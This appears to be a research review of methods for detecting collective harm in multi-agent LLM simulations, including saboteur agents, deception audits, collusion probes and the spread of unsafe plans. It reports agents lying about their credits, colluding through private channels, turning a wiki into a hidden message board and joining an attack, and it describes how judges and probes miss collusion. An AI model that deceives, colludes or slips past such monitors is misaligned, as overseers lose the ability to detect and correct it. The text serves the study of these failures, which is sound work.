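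The team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8% to 62.2%. Some of this increase may have come from the planted agent's own vote, so the researchers also ran a version in which it could announce its vote but give no reasons. Cooperation was then 38%, which suggests that the agent's arguments caused most of the increase.

Arguments can also spread bad behaviour. Hsing and colleagues trained an agent to argue for betrayal. When they placed it among agents running on Llama 3.1, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. This may be the clearest case here of one agent corrupting a group, although they had trained the agent specifically to persuade.

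### Dose, timing, position and a harmless newcomer

The dose, meaning the number of planted agents a group receives, can't be described by their share of the group alone. In a separate test by Hsing and colleagues, teams of five with one cooperative agent had cooperation rates of 36% and 80% in two scenarios. With the same 20% share in teams of 10 and 15, the rates were at least 98%. Every member hears every argument in this game, so each argument reaches more agents in a larger team.

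When agents meet only in pairs, it may take a larger share of cooperative agents to change how the others behave. Cooperative agents were also planted in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents trade food with their neighbours. Trade among the ordinary agents clearly improved only when half the population was cooperative, and then mainly late in the run.

To study timing, a researcher can add the same number of cheats in round 10 of some runs and round 100 of others. This separates the effect of timing from the effect of the number of cheats, which Ng and Shen's market could not do because later rounds always had more cheats. A researcher can also remove the planted agent to see whether its influence lasts. When Hsing and colleagues replaced a single cooperative agent with an unmodified one, cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3%, still far above the usual 24.8%. But they did this only in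 teams that were already very cooperative, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much of the influence lasted.

A planted agent's position is defined by which agents it can talk to and what those agents can do. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) made each member of five teams the saboteur in turn. The saboteur couldn't carry out the harmful action itself and had to manipulate a teammate into doing it. For 40% to 82% of the harmful actions, depending on the model, the saboteur succeeded from at least one position.

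Nöther and colleagues suggest that teams with a central coordinator, or with a fixed speaking order, are safer than teams with several layers of management. But each team had a different task, such as planning a trip or writing software. Two teams had a central coordinator, and with the model Command-R, saboteurs succeeded 12% of the time in one and 62% in the other. The task or the tools must also matter a lot. Larger teams also gave the saboteur more positions to try, which raises the chance that at least one would work. A researcher could isolate the effect of position by keeping the team and its task the same and comparing the success rate for each position.

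The researcher also needs a harmless planted agent for comparison, because any newcomer changes a group. Hsing and colleagues trained a control agent on general reasoning problems, with no lessons about cooperation. Adding one to a team raised cooperation from about 25% to 41%. The cooperative agent therefore added about 21 percentage points over the control, compared with 37 over a team with no planted agent. Cooperation fell back to around 30% when more control agents were added, so the 41% may be partly due to chance. The control is still a fairer comparison than a team with no planted agent.

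In Ng and Shen's market, the equivalent would be 16 honest newcomers who arrive in the same rounds as the saboteurs. If the honest newcomers raised everyone's score by 20% and the saboteurs raised it by only 5%, the sabotage would have done harm even though scores went up.

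## What should be measured to detect collective harm?

A researcher looking for collective harm can measure forbidden acts, the group's welfare, how that welfare is distributed, and how behaviour spreads from agent to agent. A group can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Ng and Shen judged the sabotage in their market by the honest traders' average score. They might have reached a different conclusion if they had counted broken deals or looked only at the poorest trader.

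### Forbidden acts

The simplest measure is the number of prohibited actions that agents complete. By this measure, Emergence World's GPT-5-mini town was the second safest of the five, although all its agents died.

Totals also depend on how long the agents live. The Gemini town had almost four times as many crimes as the Grok town, but it lasted almost four times as long, so both had roughly 46 crimes a day. Emergence AI reasonably reports running totals because they show bursts and plateaus, but comparing a town that survived with one that didn't requires a rate.

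Some forbidden acts help the group. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), which examines agents that break public promises, accounts for this by using a formula for the group's welfare in each game. In one game, an evening at a bar succeeds only if no more than half the agents go. If six out of ten agents announce that they will go and one of them stays home, that agent has broken its promise but prevented overcrowding. The formula classifies this broken promise as good for the group, while a simple count of broken promises would not distinguish it from one that ruined the evening.

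### The welfare of the group

Welfare can mean total earnings, food or the number of survivors. The number alive at the end is easy to count, but it ignores when the others died. *Human Values Matter* (2026) instead averages the surviving share of the population over the whole run:

nAUP = (1/T) × Σₜ (Nₜ / N₀)

Here N₀ is the starting population, Nₜ is the number alive at step t, and T is the number of steps. Suppose everyone in one town dies after day 3 of 15, and everyone in another dies after day 12. Both towns end with no survivors, but the first scores 0.2 and the second scores 0.8.

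Total earnings have a similar weakness, since a group that empties a lake of fish in two months may catch as much as one that fishes modestly all year. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), which studied simpler learning agents, therefore also recorded when, on average, agents collected their rewards. An early average suggests that they used up the resource.

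Neither measure includes outsiders, such as the customers of merchants that fix prices. To detect harm to these customers, the simulation has to compare what they pay with what they would have paid under competition.

### Who gets what

The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises as wealth becomes more concentrated:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n × Σᵢ xᵢ)

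Here xᵢ is what agent i owns and n is the number of agents. The numerator sums the differences between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice. GovSim's equality score is 1 − G, expressed as a percentage.

G can't reach 1 in a small group. It is highest when one agent owns everything, an amount X, and the other n − 1 own nothing. The owner then differs from each of the others by X, so the numerator is 2(n − 1)X and the denominator is 2nX. The maximum is therefore (n − 1)/n, which is 0.67 for three agents and 0.90 for ten.

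Emergence AI calculated the Gini coefficient in Emergence World for surviving agents only. It was 0.59 for the mixed town, which had three survivors, and 0.48 for the Claude town, which had ten. These are 89% of the maximum possible for three agents and 53% of the maximum for ten, so the raw figures understate the difference between the towns. One agent in the mixed town must have owned about nine-tenths of the credits, while the richest agent in the Claude town can't have owned more than about 58%.

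The coefficient also depends on whether dead agents are counted. If the mixed town's seven dead agents are treated as owning nothing, the town's coefficient rises to 0.88, close to the maximum of 0.90 for ten agents. Excluding the dead is valid for measuring inequality among the survivors, but including them shows what became of the original population.

Measuring inequality can reveal harm that other measures miss. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), rewards became concentrated among fewer agents when agents adopted secret tools for colluding, which counts of bluffs, challenges and wins did not directly show. But the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, ignores how much there is to share. It would be 0, meaning perfect equality, for ten agents who had one credit each and were all about to starve.

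It also doesn't identify who caused a shortage. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which puts a dominant agent in charge of a shared resource, compares each agent's take with an equal share of the sustainable amount. If five agents can safely catch 50 tons in total, each agent's share is 10 tons. An agent that takes 30 exceeds its share by 20, even if the others catch so little that the lake survives.

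### Emergence World's eleven indicators

Emergence AI combines several of these measures in a scorecard. The grouping in the table is not the company's own.

| Group | Indicator | What it measures | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and safety | Population | Agents alive after 15 days; agents added by vote | 10 alive |
| | Crime | Successful punches, thefts and arsons | None |
| | Soft violations | Lies, vote-buying, bribery and similar acts carried out through words | None |
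| Government | Voting | Share of votes in favour | 55–85% |
| | Constitution | New articles | Above zero |
| | New tools | Tools that agents wrote and registered | Above zero |
| Activity | Places | Share of buildings that at least three agents visited | None |
| | Tool use | Share of 117 lawful tools that at least three agents used | None |
| | Public writing | Blog and billboard posts | None |
| Society and economy | Relationships | Share of possible links declared; variety of types; evenness of types | Above 0.40; 0.50; 0.75 |
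| | Economy | Gini coefficient; credits given to others per agent per day | Below 0.40; above 1.0 |

The starting population is an obvious reference point, and the company says it set the three-agent minimum to exclude places and tools that only one or two agents tried. For the other numerical cut-offs, it explains what high and low values might mean but cites no earlier research or trial runs to justify the numbers.

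The voting band is hard to defend. Emergence AI says that 55% agreement is enough to pass proposals. But if every proposal in a town of ten got five votes in favour and four against, the town would score 56%, inside the healthy band, and none would pass, because each needs six votes. The company also describes the mixed town's result as near gridlock in its technical paper but as within the healthy range in its announcement, which praises the town's "substantive debate".

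None of the three towns with survivors met the standard for a healthy economy, because all had Gini coefficients above 0.40. Without ordinary runs for comparison, we cannot tell whether the economies were unhealthy or the standard was too strict. The company also classes anything above 0.60 as substantial concentration, and the mixed town narrowly missed that category even though one survivor owned about nine-tenths of the credits.

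The activity indicators are the least useful for detecting harm. The mixed town ranked first on all three, with every building visited, 82.1% of the tools in common use and 360 public posts, yet seven of its ten agents died. Emergence AI sensibly reports the indicators separately, since high activity could offset deaths in an average.

### Separating a coalition's gain from the group's loss

A low score doesn't show whether a group was incompetent or some members gained at the others' expense. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities using regret, the difference between what agents achieved and what they could have achieved.

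They give agents a cooperative task with a known scoring rule. In one setting, for example, each agent claims a software job on behalf of an engineer. The group's regret compares its actual result with the best joint one:

group regret = F(best joint choice) − F(actual choice)

F is the group's total reward. Each agent also has its own regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage is then:

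coalition advantage = average regret of the others − average regret of the coalition

Suppose four agents could earn 40 points together but earn 36, so the group's regret is 4. Two of them, Ann and Bo, have a private channel. Neither could have earned more by switching jobs, while each of the other two could have earned 2 more, so the coalition's advantage is 2. Now suppose all four chose carelessly and each could have earned 1 more. The group's regret is still 4, but the coalition's advantage is zero.

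A coalition can also gain without visibly hurting the group. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent controlling supplies usually gained an advantage when prompted to favour themselves discreetly, while the group's regret stayed about as low as it was without collusion. Coalitions prompted to damage the group, whatever the consequences, raised its regret but did worse themselves.

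The main experiment tested whether ordinary agents would collude if they had the chance. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, with no instruction or hint to collude. They tested 19 models and compared runs with the private channel to runs with only a public channel, using the same ten starting set-ups for both. A language model acting as a judge also rated the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

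The private channel raised the judge's score by 0.51 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on it. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but often don't act on the plan.

Many of these conversations may not be plotting, even "on paper". In one example, an agent with a private channel claims a job that suits it and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, which is what a good colleague would do. The lower scores on the judge's scale also cover weak hints and coordination that could be normal cooperation. A rise of half a point is therefore weak evidence of a plot, and errors by the judge could account for some of the rise.

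Private conversation did seem to help the coalition with one model, GPT-4.1 mini. The coalition's advantage rose by 2.18 over 50 starting set-ups (interval 0.07 to 4.30). But the researchers chose this model for the larger test because it had already shown a large effect, so they treat the result as exploratory.

Regret can also miss harm. If Ann and Bo take the two best jobs, the others may have nothing better left to switch to, so their individual regret can be low even though they lost out. Comparing each agent's earnings with its earnings in the runs without a private channel would reveal the loss. The regret method also requires a known scoring rule, a single round of choices and a known list of suspects, and a town like Emergence World has none of these.

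### Tracing spread

Researchers measure how a behaviour spreads between agents using the reproduction number, R, which they borrow from the study of disease. R is the average number of other agents to which one agent passes the behaviour. The behaviour tends to spread when R is above 1 and to die out when it is below 1.

It is hard to tell which agents influenced which others. If five merchants raise their prices on the same day, they may have copied each other or all read the same news. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) avoids this problem by giving one of five agents a random, meaningless codeword and recording when it appears in the others' output. Another agent is very unlikely to invent the same codeword, so its appearance is good evidence of transmission. However, an agent can repeat a word without believing it or acting on it, as Project Sid's count of "Pastafarians" showed.

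An average can also hide differences in how much each agent spreads. If ten infected agents infect ten others, each may have infected one, or a single agent may have infected all ten. In the second case, removing that agent would have stopped the outbreak. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), on attacks that spread through agents' memories, found that a few agents caused most of the infections. It also found that, for every model, the median time between an agent's infection and the infections it caused was 10 time steps, mainly because of how often the schedule gave agents a turn. Agents infected near the end had little time to infect others, which biases R downwards, so the analysis leaves out late infections.

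Some simulations assume how far ideas spread instead of measuring it. In one version of *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), the code gives an infected agent a 45% chance per step of infecting each neighbour and, unless it is one of the planted extremists, a 10% chance of recovering. With those settings, an ordinary infected agent infects any given neighbour about nine times out of ten before it recovers. The simulation can still show how agents respond to extremist ideas, but its settings largely determine how far those ideas spread.

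Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, simulated a crowd without writing a rule for passing on emotions. A language model updated each agent's mood from a description of its neighbours' faces, voices and movements. Alarm still spread outwards from the alarmed agents planted in the crowd. The alarmed share of the crowd settled above zero, whereas in a standard epidemic model with permanent recovery it would eventually fall to zero. Researchers should check that an epidemic model fits the shape of the outbreak before quoting its reproduction number (R).

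Spread also doesn't measure damage. An arsonist that burns down the whole town has an R of zero if nobody copies it.

### Mutation, contagion and recovery

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, September 2026) proposed that rare misbehaviour could become a collective failure by spreading like an epidemic. The paper was motivated partly by the July incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

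One model of how unsafe behavior spreads among agents has three processes. In mutation, an agent starts doing something unsafe during ordinary work. In contagion, another agent receives the unsafe plan and adopts it. In recovery, an infected agent corrects itself, or somebody isolates or resets it. The language model's weights never change, because the infection is in the text the agent is working from.

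If each decision has a small, independent probability p of starting something unsafe, the probability of at least one case in M decisions is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

With p at one in 10,000, a single decision is very safe, but over 10,000 decisions the probability is 63%. What happens next depends on the reproduction number at the start of an outbreak:

R₀ = λq / γ

An infected agent infects R₀ = λq/γ others on average, where λ is the rate at which it passes its plan on, q is the probability that a recipient adopts the plan, and γ is the rate of recovery. Suppose an infected agent reaches four others on average before it recovers. If q is 0.2, R₀ is 0.8, and an outbreak involves an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first. If q is 0.4, R₀ is 1.6, and the outbreak can keep growing. Making mutations rarer would reduce the number of outbreaks but not their size.

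The experiments mostly concern q. Wu and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, such as processing a refund or releasing software, and ran three versions of each once per model. The agent received an ordinary task, a direct harmful request, or a half-finished piece of harmful work with the instruction "Continue". A version of Qwen with weakened safeguards had produced the half-finished work, which stopped just before the harmful action. The table shows how often four models carried out the harmful action.

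| Model | Ordinary task | Direct request | Half-finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

For DeepSeek, nine scenarios became harmful when the request was presented as half-finished work, and none became safe, which is strong evidence of an effect within this set of tasks. For Qwen, two became harmful and one became safe, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

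A separate test checked whether agents that are supposed to work in isolation could communicate. Using the default settings of a popular coding scaffold, the researchers passed three messages between two supposedly separate environments. They supplied the address themselves and no model took part, so the test shows that a channel existed but doesn't show whether agents would find it.

Wu and colleagues didn't measure λ, γ or R₀, and no agent in these experiments received an unsafe plan from another and then passed it on. The half-finished work also appeared as the agent's own history, so the results may reflect agents' reluctance to abandon a task more than their trust in a neighbour.

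The mutation rate is just as uncertain. The researchers calculate that even if an agent does no harm in 20 ordinary tasks, its true rate could be as high as 13.9%. The recovery rate can't be inferred from the share of harmless outcomes either. When DeepSeek received only part of the unsafe work, it never did the harmful thing, but it timed out or left the task unresolved every time instead of completing it safely.

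### Fixing the measures before the run

With so many measures available, a researcher who chooses among them after reading the logs can make almost any town look dangerous or safe. Emergence AI's paper recommends committing to a broad description of a population from the start. But Emergence AI assigned the five towns' overall labels itself, and the labels don't always match their definitions. It labelled the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction", which requires an intact population, although every agent had died. The town fits the definition of "collapse", which requires fewer than half the agents to remain. Emergence AI plans to have a language model apply the labels, but that won't fix the definitions.

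A written plan should state what counts as one violation. The company's classifier flagged 29 deceptive messages in the Claude town, but these came from about six episodes, because a lie sent to five neighbours counted five times. Eleven of the messages were part of experiments in which agents openly planned to spread false claims and measure the response. The town therefore had 29, 18 or about six deceptions, depending on counting rules that the researchers could have set before the run.

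If the researcher wants a single score, the plan should also specify how to combine the measures. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines five measures from GovSim. It gives survival time, survival rate and overuse a quarter of the weight each, and earnings and equality an eighth each. Suppose one of five agents takes the whole sustainable catch every month. If every measure runs from 0 to 1 and the group gets full marks on everything except equality, the group scores 0.90. That score may be acceptable in a study of whether the lake survives, but it would be a poor measure of whether the agents survive, because four of them get nothing.

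Before adding a saboteur to a simulated market, a researcher could run the market several times without one and record how much theft, inequality and hardship normally occur. The researcher can then set the threshold for harm well outside that range, and state in the plan whether dead agents count and when measurement stops.

No measurement plan will anticipate every harm. For example, few researchers would have thought to count agents that beg for credits while they still have some. When such behavior appears, researchers can report it as an unplanned finding, define it, and count it in new runs.

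## How reliable is automated analysis of the logs?

The five towns in Emergence World produced 70,489 logged actions, too many for a small team to read closely. Researchers therefore often use a judge model, a language model that labels or scores what agents said and did. Judge models detect some behaviours well and others badly, so their counts are not reliable until someone has checked them.

### From log to finding

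Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations, set out a standard procedure in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. Applied to a sandbox, and with a check against recorded facts, it looks roughly like this:

1. The software stores every action in a structured event log, with the time, the agent, the tool and the result.
2. A filter removes broken runs and selects the relevant rows, such as messages about money.
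3. A judge model labels each row using written definitions, and quotes the passage that supports each label.
4. Code or an auditor compares the flagged claims with recorded facts, such as account balances.
5. People label a sample without seeing the judge's labels, and the researchers compare the two.

Dubois and colleagues used most of these steps to find out how often agents refused to attempt hacking challenges. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals because the models phrased them in many different ways. A judge model did much better, matching the human labels on 99% of 400 samples. But a refusal is usually visible in the text, while a reader can't tell from the sentence "I have no credits left" alone whether it is a lie.

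Reading logs can also reveal faults in the environment. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in a customer-service test. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that models could solve five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Similarly, an agent that looks uncooperative in a sandbox may have been using a broken tool.

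Two numbers describe a judge's errors:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all real cases

Suppose a town's log contains 10,000 messages. The judge flags 60 as lies, and people confirm 45 of them, so precision is 75%. To estimate recall, people also have to read messages that the judge didn't flag. If they read 500 of these at random and find two lies, the 9,940 unflagged messages probably contain about 40 lies, and recall is about 53%. But this estimate is imprecise because it is based on only two lies. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed lies is about 5 to 143, so recall could be anywhere from 24% to 90%.

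Whether misses or false alarms matter more depends on the question. Kirgis and colleagues point out that someone looking for a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, should mainly avoid misses, because people can easily review a few false alarms. Comparing two towns requires knowing both error rates in each town. If a judge misses half the lies in one town and a tenth in the other, the town with more lies can appear to have fewer.

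### The deception audit in Emergence World

Emergence AI used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge and gave it the actions in batches of 50. The researchers then checked every deception flag against the record of credit transfers and, where relevant, the votes, proposals and actions in the log.

| Town | Verified | Could not be checked | False | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18, plus 11 declared experiments | 0 | 0 | 29 |
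| Mixed | 12 | 9 | 7 | 28 |
| Gemini | 5 | 8 | 3 | 16 |
| Grok | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the mixed town, precision was between 43% (if none of the nine uncheckable claims were lies) and 75% (if all of them were). In the Gemini town, it was between 31% and 81%.

Some of the false flags were true reports of crimes. One agent in the Gemini town complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson. Both crimes appear in the log, but the judge labelled the complaint a fabrication. An operator who used such labels to decide which agents to shut down would remove honest witnesses. The judge also labelled offers to pay for votes as deception, although they contained no false statements.

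The judge was no better at counting crimes. It counted 414 violations of all kinds in the Grok town, more than twice the 183 crimes in the announcement, partly because it included failed attempts and later mentions of the same crime. Emergence AI sensibly counted crimes from the tool records instead.

Checking a statement against the records can show that it was false, but calling it a lie also requires evidence that the agent knew. The audit has good evidence of this for Mira, an agent in the Grok town. Mira repeatedly told others that it was dying and needed one credit while it held about 15. The audit is less convincing about Genome, an agent in the mixed town. Two seconds after a transfer failed, Genome announced that it had sent the credit, but it may not yet have processed the error. The audit also treats an agent called Lux as a fabrication, but the Town Hall had marked a proposal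 to create Lux as implemented, so agents may have believed that Lux existed.

The Claude town had no crimes but the most verified lies, 18. This doesn't show that Claude agents were the most dishonest. They lived much longer than the Grok agents and probably took at least 18,000 actions, compared with about 4,000 in the Grok town. At that count, the Claude town's rate was no higher than about one verified lie per 1,000 actions, which was about the same as the Grok town's. The Claude agents' lies were also unusually easy to verify, since almost all of them concerned credit balances, whereas a Gemini agent's claim to have rewritten the ledger couldn't be checked. If all nine uncheckable claims in the mixed town were lies, that town would have had 21, more than the Claude town.

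These counts are even less informative about the deception that the judge missed. The researchers checked the flagged actions but do not report checking a sample of the roughly 70,400 unflagged ones. If one in 1,000 of those contained a lie, the judge would have missed about 70 lies, compared with the 39 verified across all five towns. The researchers did check that the judge had caught every punch, theft and arson, but those actions are calls to tools named after them, which are much easier to catch than a misleading promise.

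The judge probably also missed some harmful actions. The software cut the details of each action to 300 characters and showed the judge only the other actions in the same batch, so it could easily miss a lie that contradicted something said two days earlier. When a request to the judge failed, the software recorded the whole batch as harmless, which affected up to 200 actions in each of the Claude and Grok towns. Emergence AI acknowledges these limits and treats its counts as minimums. The researchers could measure the share of lies about money that the judge caught by using code to find every message in which an agent states its own balance and compare the figure with the ledger.

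### A false positive on a public wiki

Logs from agents outside sandboxes raise similar problems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents turned a little-used German programming wiki into a private message board for about two months. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, discovered the posts and published the data. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) used this data to test whether the agents coordinated more than chance would predict, and found that the first version of the test was wrong.

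The test looked at pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours and counted the pairs made by different agents. It then shuffled the agents' names among the edits 2,000 times and counted again. If the real count was higher than in almost every shuffle, agents were apparently gathering on the same pages at the same times. The usual formula is:

p = (1 + shuffles at least as extreme as the real log) / (1 + all shuffles)

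Murtuza noticed that the real count, 2,286,667, was exactly the number of pairs in the test, because the code had removed all pairs by the same agent before the shuffling began. No shuffle matched that count, so p was 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, which had looked like strong evidence of coordination.

A page with three edits shows why this guarantees a significant result. Agent A made the first two edits and agent B made the third. Two of the three possible pairs are by different agents, and the faulty code keeps only those two, so the real count is two out of two. Shuffling B's name to the first or second edit turns one of those pairs into a pair by A alone, and the count falls to one. With all three pairs included, every shuffle gives two pairs by different agents, and the test correctly gives no significant result.

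Murtuza rebuilt the test with all pairs included, and left out a few very busy pages and agents with fewer than five edits. Different agents made 24,052 of the 27,162 remaining pairs (88.55%), a significantly smaller share than in the shuffled logs (p ≈ 0.001). This reversed the earlier result, because pairs by the same agent were now more common than chance would predict. Both p-values are the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can produce in their respective tests, so the direction of the results is much more informative than the difference between the p-values.

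Busy pages could also have distorted the result, because almost every visitor edits them, whether or not they coordinate. Including eight such pages, among them the wiki's front page, raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513 and the share by different agents to 95.17%. Murtuza first removed these pages from the whole analysis, but this also discarded the front page, which agents had repeatedly vandalised and a volunteer moderator had restored at least nine times. The final version leaves them out only of tests that their size would distort.

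Another mistake hid rare behaviours. The program gave each edit a single label, from the first rule that matched it. The rule for coordination was so broad that it matched most edits before the program reached the rules for four other behaviours, which all had counts of zero. Murtuza replaced the single label with a separate yes-or-no label for each behaviour. The rule for communication also needed new search terms. It looked for words such as "message" and "reply" and found only 33 cases, but the agents used words such as "relay" and "cohort". A rule based on their vocabulary found 4,320 cases among 13,692 edits. Murtuza checked 132 of these, and each contained at least one of the stronger terms. This check is weak because the rule had selected the edits for containing such words, and it can't show how many messages the rule missed.

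The remaining zeros came from errors in joining the data. One file gave page names with a prefix and another gave them without it, so none of 5,217 deletions matched a page's history. Fixing the names matched 3,969 of them. The code had also removed inactive agents too early and dropped some dates without warning. After fixing these errors and using an overlooked field, Murtuza found 62 edits in which 53 differently named agents restored pages that the moderator had deleted.

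The corrected test shows that coordination between agents didn't dominate the timing of edits. It doesn't rule out coordination, and the agents' posts plainly include messages to each other. The test was also poorly suited to detecting coordination, because ten edits in a row by one agent create 45 same-agent pairs, so a few long editing sessions can outweigh many brief exchanges.

A better comparison would choose the pairs without looking at who wrote them, keep each session whole, and swap the times of sessions between agents that started together on similar tasks. This would preserve long sessions, popular pages and the hours when many agents were active, and disrupt only whether agents reached the same page at about the same time. The researcher should fix the time window in advance, look for deviations in both directions, and report the direction of the result.

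The logs themselves can also be inaccurate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the July attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were false in places. They also merged two categories of message because their classifier couldn't reliably tell them apart.

### Do collusion detectors detect collusion?

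Agents can also collude without saying so, which leaves a judge that reads only their messages with little evidence. Some researchers therefore use probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes and generates text). *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports almost perfect results in several settings, measured by AUROC, the probability that a random case of collusion gets a higher score than a random harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

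Mohsin and Rahman (2026) argue in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that much of this success comes from how researchers test the probes. They simulated committees of three to eight agents that talked for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 of the discussions, some agents had secret instructions to push the option the evidence didn't support.

Researchers have often scored the discussions after the vote. A simple rule that flags any vote for the bad option then reaches an AUROC of 0.990, because the votes reveal the outcome. The rule detects nothing before the vote. The AUROC for two judge models that read the public conversation was also lower before the vote, at 0.67 compared with 0.97 after it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every attempt before the vote, including those that later fail.

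In the earlier tests, every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent decided to do. To separate the two, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The published type of probe couldn't distinguish these refusers from colluders (0.46). A probe trained with refusers as negative examples scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once the researchers removed the instructions and private messages from the model's input. Some of this drop may have come from giving the probe unfamiliar input, but it still suggests that the probe had relied mainly on the instruction.

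Comparisons with text-based detectors can mislead too. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the bad option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built the best detector they could from agents' public positions, and it caught only 5% of attempts when they allowed false alarms in 1% of harmless discussions. Their strongest probe caught 86%. Most of this gap exists because the probe has access to traces of the instruction, while the public record often contains no evidence.

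But the probes detect more than instructions. When the researchers trained the collusive goal into the model and removed it from the prompt, their strongest probe still separated these agents from controls almost perfectly. Another probe, trained on agents that had freely chosen to join or refuse, scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. This is decent evidence that the activations contain some information about the decision itself.

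The best version of that second probe caught 45% of attempts with the same 1% false-alarm rate, which is too weak for a population where collusion is rare. If ten of 10,000 discussions involved collusion, it would catch four or five of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

These results come mostly from agents that researchers had told to collude. Rose and colleagues found that detection transferred only partially to collusion that arose without instructions. In one such setting, agents put their coordination into words in two of 229 collusive episodes, so a judge reading the transcripts would probably have missed almost all of it. Mohsin and Rahman tried their probe on a different set, where agents colluded openly, and it did no better than chance, while a simple word-counting program scored 0.89. The best method therefore depends on how the agents collude, which a researcher usually doesn't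 know in advance.

### How to check an analysis

Suppose a judge flags 60 messages in a simulated market as price-fixing. The researcher can first check the ledger to see whether the merchants charged the price they had discussed. Proposals that were never carried out should be counted separately. In Emergence World's Grok town, agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the audit confirmed only two completed deals across all five towns.

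The researcher should also use a second judge from a different model family, because Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes favour text from models similar to themselves. Emergence AI's judge came from the same family as the Gemini agents. Mohsin and Rahman instead used a Mistral model to label messages written by a Qwen model. Three people also labelled 60 of the messages, and their majority label matched the Mistral model's on 97% of them. Two judges can still make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't replace human labels. If the researcher changes either judge, they need to check it again.

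Both judges then need labelled negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble the harm. For price-fixing, these could include a merchant that refuses an offer to collude, one that truthfully reports a rival's scheme, and two that use a private channel only to avoid ordering the same stock. A judge that flags refusals as often as offers is detecting the topic of price-fixing, so its count doesn't measure how many merchants took part.

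Finally, the researcher can run the whole analysis on merchants that never interacted. Each merchant trades alone with the same customers and news, and the researcher merges the logs as if they came from one market. Any coordination the analysis finds there is an artifact. If prices match in 60% of weeks in the real market and 55% in the merged logs, contact between merchants can explain little of the matching. Mohsin and Rahman found a similar problem in an early version of their test, where the probe always flagged a "colluder" that had no partner.

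## How much of the behaviour is written into the prompt?

Even if a judge model correctly counts every case of price-fixing in a simulated market, the merchants may have fixed prices only because their instructions pushed them to. A researcher has to find out how much of the behaviour was written into the prompt before calling the result a collective failure.

The most obvious way for a prompt to predetermine a result is to name the behaviour. In Project Sid, for example, one influencer's instructions contained the tax rate that the village later adopted. A prompt can also set a goal that implies the behaviour. An agent told to fit in, for instance, will probably agree with its neighbours. A prompt can also contain facts about the whole group that no member could have observed, such as a complete list of who likes whom. The agent can then complete the pattern in the list without having dealt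 with anyone.

Implied goals are the hardest to spot because they can look like ordinary business advice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish and colleagues let pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Two sellers set prices for 300 periods, and each could see the other's past prices but couldn't send messages. Both versions of the prompt set maximum long-run profit as the goal, and neither mentioned collusion. One included a warning against actions that would undermine profitability, while the other included encouragement to explore and a reminder that undercutting a competitor can increase sales.

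With the warning, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of 21 runs. With the other wording, they did so in 29%. The competitive level here is the price at which neither seller could gain by changing only its own price. A real company might well warn a pricing agent to protect its profits, and the high prices would then harm customers. But quoting 76% as the rate at which DeepSeek agents overcharge would be misleading, because changing one paragraph of advice moved the rate by 47 percentage points.

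### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) measures how common such prompts are. The September 2026 version covers 576 simulation studies from 350 papers, published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR is made up of the initials of six principles.

| Principle | What it requires | How the auditors judged it | Studies that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another | Agents had at least one of six kinds of personal detail, such as age, values or personality | 85.4% |
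| Interaction | Agents respond to each other | One agent's output affected another agent | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry something over from earlier rounds | There were several rounds and some form of memory | 83.5% |
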